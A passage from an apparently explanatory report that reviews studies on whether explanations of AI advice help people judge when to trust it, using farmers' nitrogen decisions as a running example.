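| 40 of 100 | 60 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 40 of 100 | 80 | 32 | 12 | 44 |

When the app is right 75% of the time, the explanation adds ten correct decisions, even though farmers now catch half as many errors. When the app is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation makes their decisions worse. With two options, the share of correct decisions is

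q × f + (1 − q) × o

where q is the share of advice that is right, f is the share of right advice that people follow, and o is the share of wrong advice that they override. An explanation that helps people spot errors raises o without lowering f. One that merely persuades them raises f and lowers o. Overall accuracy can rise in both cases, so researchers need to report f and o separately.

Even these two rates count all errors equally, although a small error in the amount of nitrogen costs far less than a large one. A better measure would weight each decision by its result.

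### What an explanation could be worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves the results of people's decisions, and comparing that improvement with the largest one possible.

The two-soil wheat district can illustrate the calculation. As before, we measure average profit relative to using the low rate everywhere. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the average effect of nitrogen would choose the high rate for every field and gain 0.30 t/ha. One who also knew each field's soil would choose the high rate only on poor soil and gain 0.40 t/ha. Guo and colleagues call the difference the theoretic value of explanation:

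R(features) − R(no features) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 t/ha

where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets.

Farmers already know something about their soil, so not all of this is available to an explanation. Suppose that farmers who get the recommendation without an explanation keep to their current choices, which gain 0.35 t/ha. The human-complementary value is what remains:

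R(features) − R(farmers' choices) = 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 t/ha

The behavioural value is the effect an explanation actually has. Researchers can estimate it by giving the explanation to a random half of the farmers. If those farmers gained 0.37 t/ha and the others 0.35, the behavioural value would be 0.02 t/ha, or 40% of the maximum possible.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from a case's features and the model's prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can only help people who don't make full use of that information. But the proof assumes that the ideal decision-maker also knows how the features relate to the outcome, which farmers often don't. Unlike a SHAP score, a causal explanation can supply that knowledge.

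Guo and colleagues applied their measure to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher when the software highlighted words that had influenced the AI, but also 7 points higher when it highlighted random words, so the content of the highlights can explain only a small part of the gain. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in the hotel-review experiment followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, even random ones.

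In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by 2 points at most. The explanations added little information to people's own judgements. Guo and colleagues argue that their calculation would have predicted this result. A developer of farm software could likewise predict the effect of explanations by first recording what farmers choose without them.

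### Explanations that increase agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, advised them. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice agreed with a panel of three car experts 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read a short explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw two extra assessments from the model, one based on photographs alone and one on technical specifications alone.

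| What people saw | Followed right advice (% of all decisions) | Overrode right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Advice and explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Advice and separate assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

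Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points among people who also saw the separate assessments. The gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often. People with explanations followed correct advice more often than people without them (74.6% versus 69.9%), but they overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% versus 40.0%). The second difference could easily be chance, and the study could have missed a small improvement, since it had only about 480 decisions on wrong advice with explanations and 480 without. Still, the results give no evidence that explanations helped people find errors. Every group did worse than the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI.

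More worryingly, people treated agreement between the two separate assessments as evidence that the advice was right, even though the researchers had arranged for it to be right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

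An adviser could easily mislead farmers by presenting the five statistical methods in the Greek cotton study as five separate confirmations of its result, when the same missing confounder would bias all five.

When a study doesn't separate right advice from wrong, greater reliance on an AI is an improvement only if the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. Röber and colleagues, for example, found that interval counterfactuals made people rely more on an AI's house-price predictions than no explanation did, and they treat this as demonstrated trust. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the houses, because people in every group then relied on the AI most of the time.

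### Explanations and evidence

People were much better at telling right advice from wrong in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 208 people checked eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents of evidence for each claim, then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

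The explanations did not cause this difference. One group read why the AI reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. However, 83% of the people without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The explanations seem to have replaced some checking without making decisions better or worse.

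We can't compare the rates in the car and fact-checking studies directly, partly because the fact-checkers faced no penalty for choosing "more research". But evidence that people can check is a plausible reason for the difference. *Is That Clear?* cites a chatbot study that found a similar pattern, in which explanations increased reliance while links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

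A farm adviser's explanation can describe how the software reached its advice, for example "The model recommends the high rate because your soil is poor." It can also give the farmer evidence to examine, such as "Here are the yields from 12 trials on soil like yours."

### When graphs help

Argument maps can help people find errors in some tasks. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns a language model's written reasoning into such a map. The boxes contain premises and conclusions, and the lines show which statements support or oppose others. These maps are not causal graphs, because a line represents a reason to believe something, not an effect in the world.

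In the study, 204 participants each answered 15 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, read the model's reasoning as a graph or as text, and could then change their answer. For five questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Some participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a park, and others solved visual puzzles about patterns of shapes.

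| Difference with graphs instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong AI answers that people corrected | 12.7 points higher | 23.3 points lower |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

With verbal puzzles, graphs also made people follow fewer of the wrong answers, a drop of 14.4 percentage points. This benefit appeared only on hard questions and seemed to be concentrated among people who like effortful thinking. With visual puzzles, graphs made people reject more of the right answers too. With both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions.

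Wang, Ma and colleagues think that graphs work when their structure matches that of the problem. A verbal puzzle is a chain of logical steps, and a graph lets people inspect them one at a time, while an abstract map of a visual puzzle draws attention away from the picture. Causal advice is closer to the verbal puzzles because it also consists of linked claims. But the benefit may not carry over to farm advice, because people can check a puzzle's steps using only what is on the screen, and a farmer can't check an arrow from nitrogen to yield that way.

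### Showing the predicted result

A causal explanation usually predicts the result of each option, for example that the high nitrogen rate will add grain worth more than the extra nitrogen. In a 2022 pilot study of this type of explanation, Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 people to decide whether to lend money to 12 applicants. An AI recommended whether to lend to each applicant and was right about eight of them. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw how important each feature was to the model, and a third saw the predicted profit or loss from each option.

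People who saw predicted outcomes followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for people who saw no explanation and 62.5% for people who saw feature scores. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.14), and overall accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three groups. Most of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI predicted a loss. In those cases, people followed 80.6% of the recommendations when they saw the prediction and 70.7% when they saw no explanation.

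This is only weak evidence, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. The software recommends whichever option has the better predicted outcome, so the prediction always supports the recommendation, even when both are wrong. The same is true of causal advice. If a hidden confounder inflates the estimated effect of nitrogen, the app will recommend too much nitrogen and give the inflated figure as the reason. A farmer can catch the error only by knowing something outside the estimate, such as that the fields given less nitrogen were badly drained.

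### Leaving out causes that people expect

Adding information can therefore make people trust advice too much, but people can also trust a sound model too little when information is left out. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022) showed 150 Americans causal diagrams of eight topics, such as why hair turns grey, based on scientific literature. Some diagrams were complete, while others left out either the cause people had mentioned most often in a pilot test (ageing, for grey hair) or the one mentioned least often (illness).

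| Diagram | Trust (0 to 6) | Usefulness for decisions (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Most expected cause missing | 3.95 | 3.63 |
| Complete | 4.27 | 3.90 |
| Least expected cause missing | 4.50 | 4.01 |

People trusted a diagram less when it left out a cause they expected, and often attributed the omission to its maker's ignorance. They trusted a diagram most when it left out a cause that few people think of, even more than they trusted the complete diagram. Their trust seems to have depended partly on how well a diagram matched what they already believed. An important cause that is new to a farmer could therefore make the farmer trust a model less.

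These results are in tension with the finding that people decide best with a short diagram. A farmer choosing between two nitrogen rates may need to know only the effect of nitrogen and its cost, but might distrust a diagram of wheat yields that doesn't mention rain.

In a second experiment, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh removed a step from within a causal chain instead of a whole path, and this did not harm people's opinions of the diagrams. The most common explanation for the gap was that the rest of the diagram implied the missing step. This suggests that an adviser could shorten the path from nitrogen through leaf growth to grain, but keep rain in the diagram with a note that it doesn't change the choice of rate. Nobody has tested that design on farmers, and the experiments measured only ratings, so we don't know whether people would have rejected good advice because of a missing cause.

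### False causal stories

A causal explanation can also be persuasive when it is false. Suppose a farmer treats 8 of 16 fields with a leaf spray that has no effect on yield, and four of the sprayed fields and four of the others yield well. The spray makes leaves glossy, but only on crops that are already thriving, so only the four sprayed fields with good yields have glossy leaves. A seller could claim that the spray raises yields by making leaves glossy, and truthfully point out that only sprayed crops have glossy leaves and that every crop with glossy leaves yields well.

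This suggests a causal chain from spray through glossy leaves to yield. Half of the sprayed fields are glossy, all glossy fields yield well, and so do 4 of the 12 fields that aren't glossy. Someone who believes in the chain will calculate the chance of a good yield as

- with the spray: ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔
- without the spray: ⅓

The real chance is ½ in both cases. Glossiness is a collider because both the spray and the crop's health affect it, but the story presents it as a mediator.

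Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, ran an experiment with data of this form, using colours and symbols instead of crops. Participants chose how often to play blue or green. Colour had no effect on the result, and any departure from an even split cost them money. Only a quarter of about 1,500 online participants chose a roughly even split, even before Charles and Kendall showed them a statement that was true of the data but suggested a false causal model. One statement favoured blue and another green, and people's choices after reading them differed by an average of 18 percentage points.

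The story that favoured blue still persuaded many people when blue cut the chance of a good result from two-thirds to one-third. People also produced false stories without help. When Charles and Kendall asked participants to write advice for others, about half of the advice described causal relationships that did not exist, and some of it misled the people who read it. Showing people an accurate summary beside the false story helped somewhat, as their choices then tended to fall between those that the two recommended.

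Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, found people harder to mislead. Their participants chose between two advisers with conflicting causal models, and could consult up to 18 charts showing how the variables were related. Three-fifths consistently rejected models that contradicted the charts. Another fifth noticed contradictions in simple correlations but missed those that appeared only after holding a third variable fixed. The remaining fifth did not use the data consistently. Tripling the payments did not change these results.

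When participants couldn't check the models, about two-thirds cautiously chose the option with the better worst case, and the rest chose the one with the best promised outcome.

Several differences could explain why people did better in this experiment. Charles and Kendall's participants had to count combinations in a table, while Ambuehl and Thysen's could see from a chart whether two variables were related. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants also knew from the start that the two advisers disagreed. This suggests that a farm adviser should show a rival explanation next to the preferred one, with a chart that would look different depending on which is right. But some rival explanations, such as the two accounts of why weedy fields yield less, fit every chart equally well, so even careful readers will have no reason to reject the wrong one.

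### Why false causes are hard to dispel

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) proves that it is often easier to convince someone that a causal link exists than that it doesn't. In the paper's model, a sender chooses which variables to reveal, and a receiver sees the true data on those variables. A naive receiver believes any causal story that fits the data, while a sophisticated receiver believes one only if the data rule out the alternatives.

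In one example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. It doesn't, and graduates earn more only because ability and social skills help people both to get the degree and to earn more. The school reveals one more variable, work experience, which is unrelated to having an MBA in general but related to it among people with the same earnings. From this pattern, even a sophisticated employee concludes that earnings are a collider, a variable affected by both experience and the MBA, and so wrongly believes that the MBA raises earnings.

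The employer now tries to correct this belief by pointing out the role of ability. But among equally able people, those with an MBA still earn more, because they have better social skills. The employee will keep believing in the causal link until the employer reveals every common cause. By contrast, someone who wants to establish a true causal link often needs to reveal only one or two well-chosen variables.

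This is a theorem about idealised reasoners, and Burkovskaya and Starkov did not test it on people. It also concerns records of what people chose to do. A trial of the leaf spray on randomly chosen strips would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to list the common causes. An adviser who wants to talk a farmer out of a useless product may do better with a local trial than with a causal graph.

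### What is known about farmers

A brief search found no experiment that gives farmers causal and non-causal explanations of the same advice, and no study that compares how much farmers' trust depends on explanations, a track record, local trials or a human adviser.

The closest research is about what farmers want. *Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025) examines what different types of dairy farmer need from explanations, and *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) covers the views of dairy farmers and software providers. Designers need this information, but the results for argument maps suggest that they should not choose a format based on preference alone.

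The available figures on AI advisory services describe use more than trust. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* cites a system that has served more than 15,000 farmers and gave them actionable guidance about 75% of the time. Actionable guidance can still be wrong, so this figure doesn't show whether the farmers' trust matched the quality of the advice. The paper also cites a study that links the use of generative AI to more effective work by agricultural advisers, but this link may partly reflect differences between the advisers who choose to use it and those who don't.

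*Is That Clear?* cites chatbot research in which both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Those questions may be how a farmer tells a chat-based adviser that a field floods or that the wheat is for milling. The paper also cites evidence that people rely less on a chatbot's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, and that questions designed to make people think about an answer help them notice flawed claims. A chat-based adviser could therefore ask the farmer what might make this field different before giving its recommendation.

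Without a direct comparison, the best way to judge each source of trust is by whether it helps the farmer tell when the advice is wrong. A track record can do this if it is specific. Mishra and colleagues cite experiments in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong when they learned how likely the advice was to be correct, or in which kinds of case the AI tended to be accurate. Separate success rates for clay, sand and peat soils would help farmers decide when to follow the app, while a single national rate would mainly change how often they follow it.

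A local trial gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a season and can detect only fairly large differences. A human adviser can catch software's mistakes but will also make some, and the agronomists in the English wheat trials did both.

An explanation probably helps most when it gives the farmer something to check, as in the version of the nitrogen advice that includes its assumptions. This is the best reason to expect causal explanations to help people judge when to trust advice, but it is still a hypothesis.

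Researchers could test whether causal explanations help farmers tell right advice from wrong by using fields where trials have already measured the response to nitrogen. They would randomly assign farmers to see the recommendation alone, with a correlational explanation, with a causal explanation, or with a causal explanation and its assumptions. Some recommendations would be wrong, some of them because of a confounder that local farmers could recognise. If farmers shown no explanation override 40% of wrong recommendations, each group would need to make about 385 independent decisions on wrong advice for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The researchers would also have to check that farmers given explanations followed right advice as often as those given none, since an explanation full of caveats could make farmers reject more advice, whether right or wrong.
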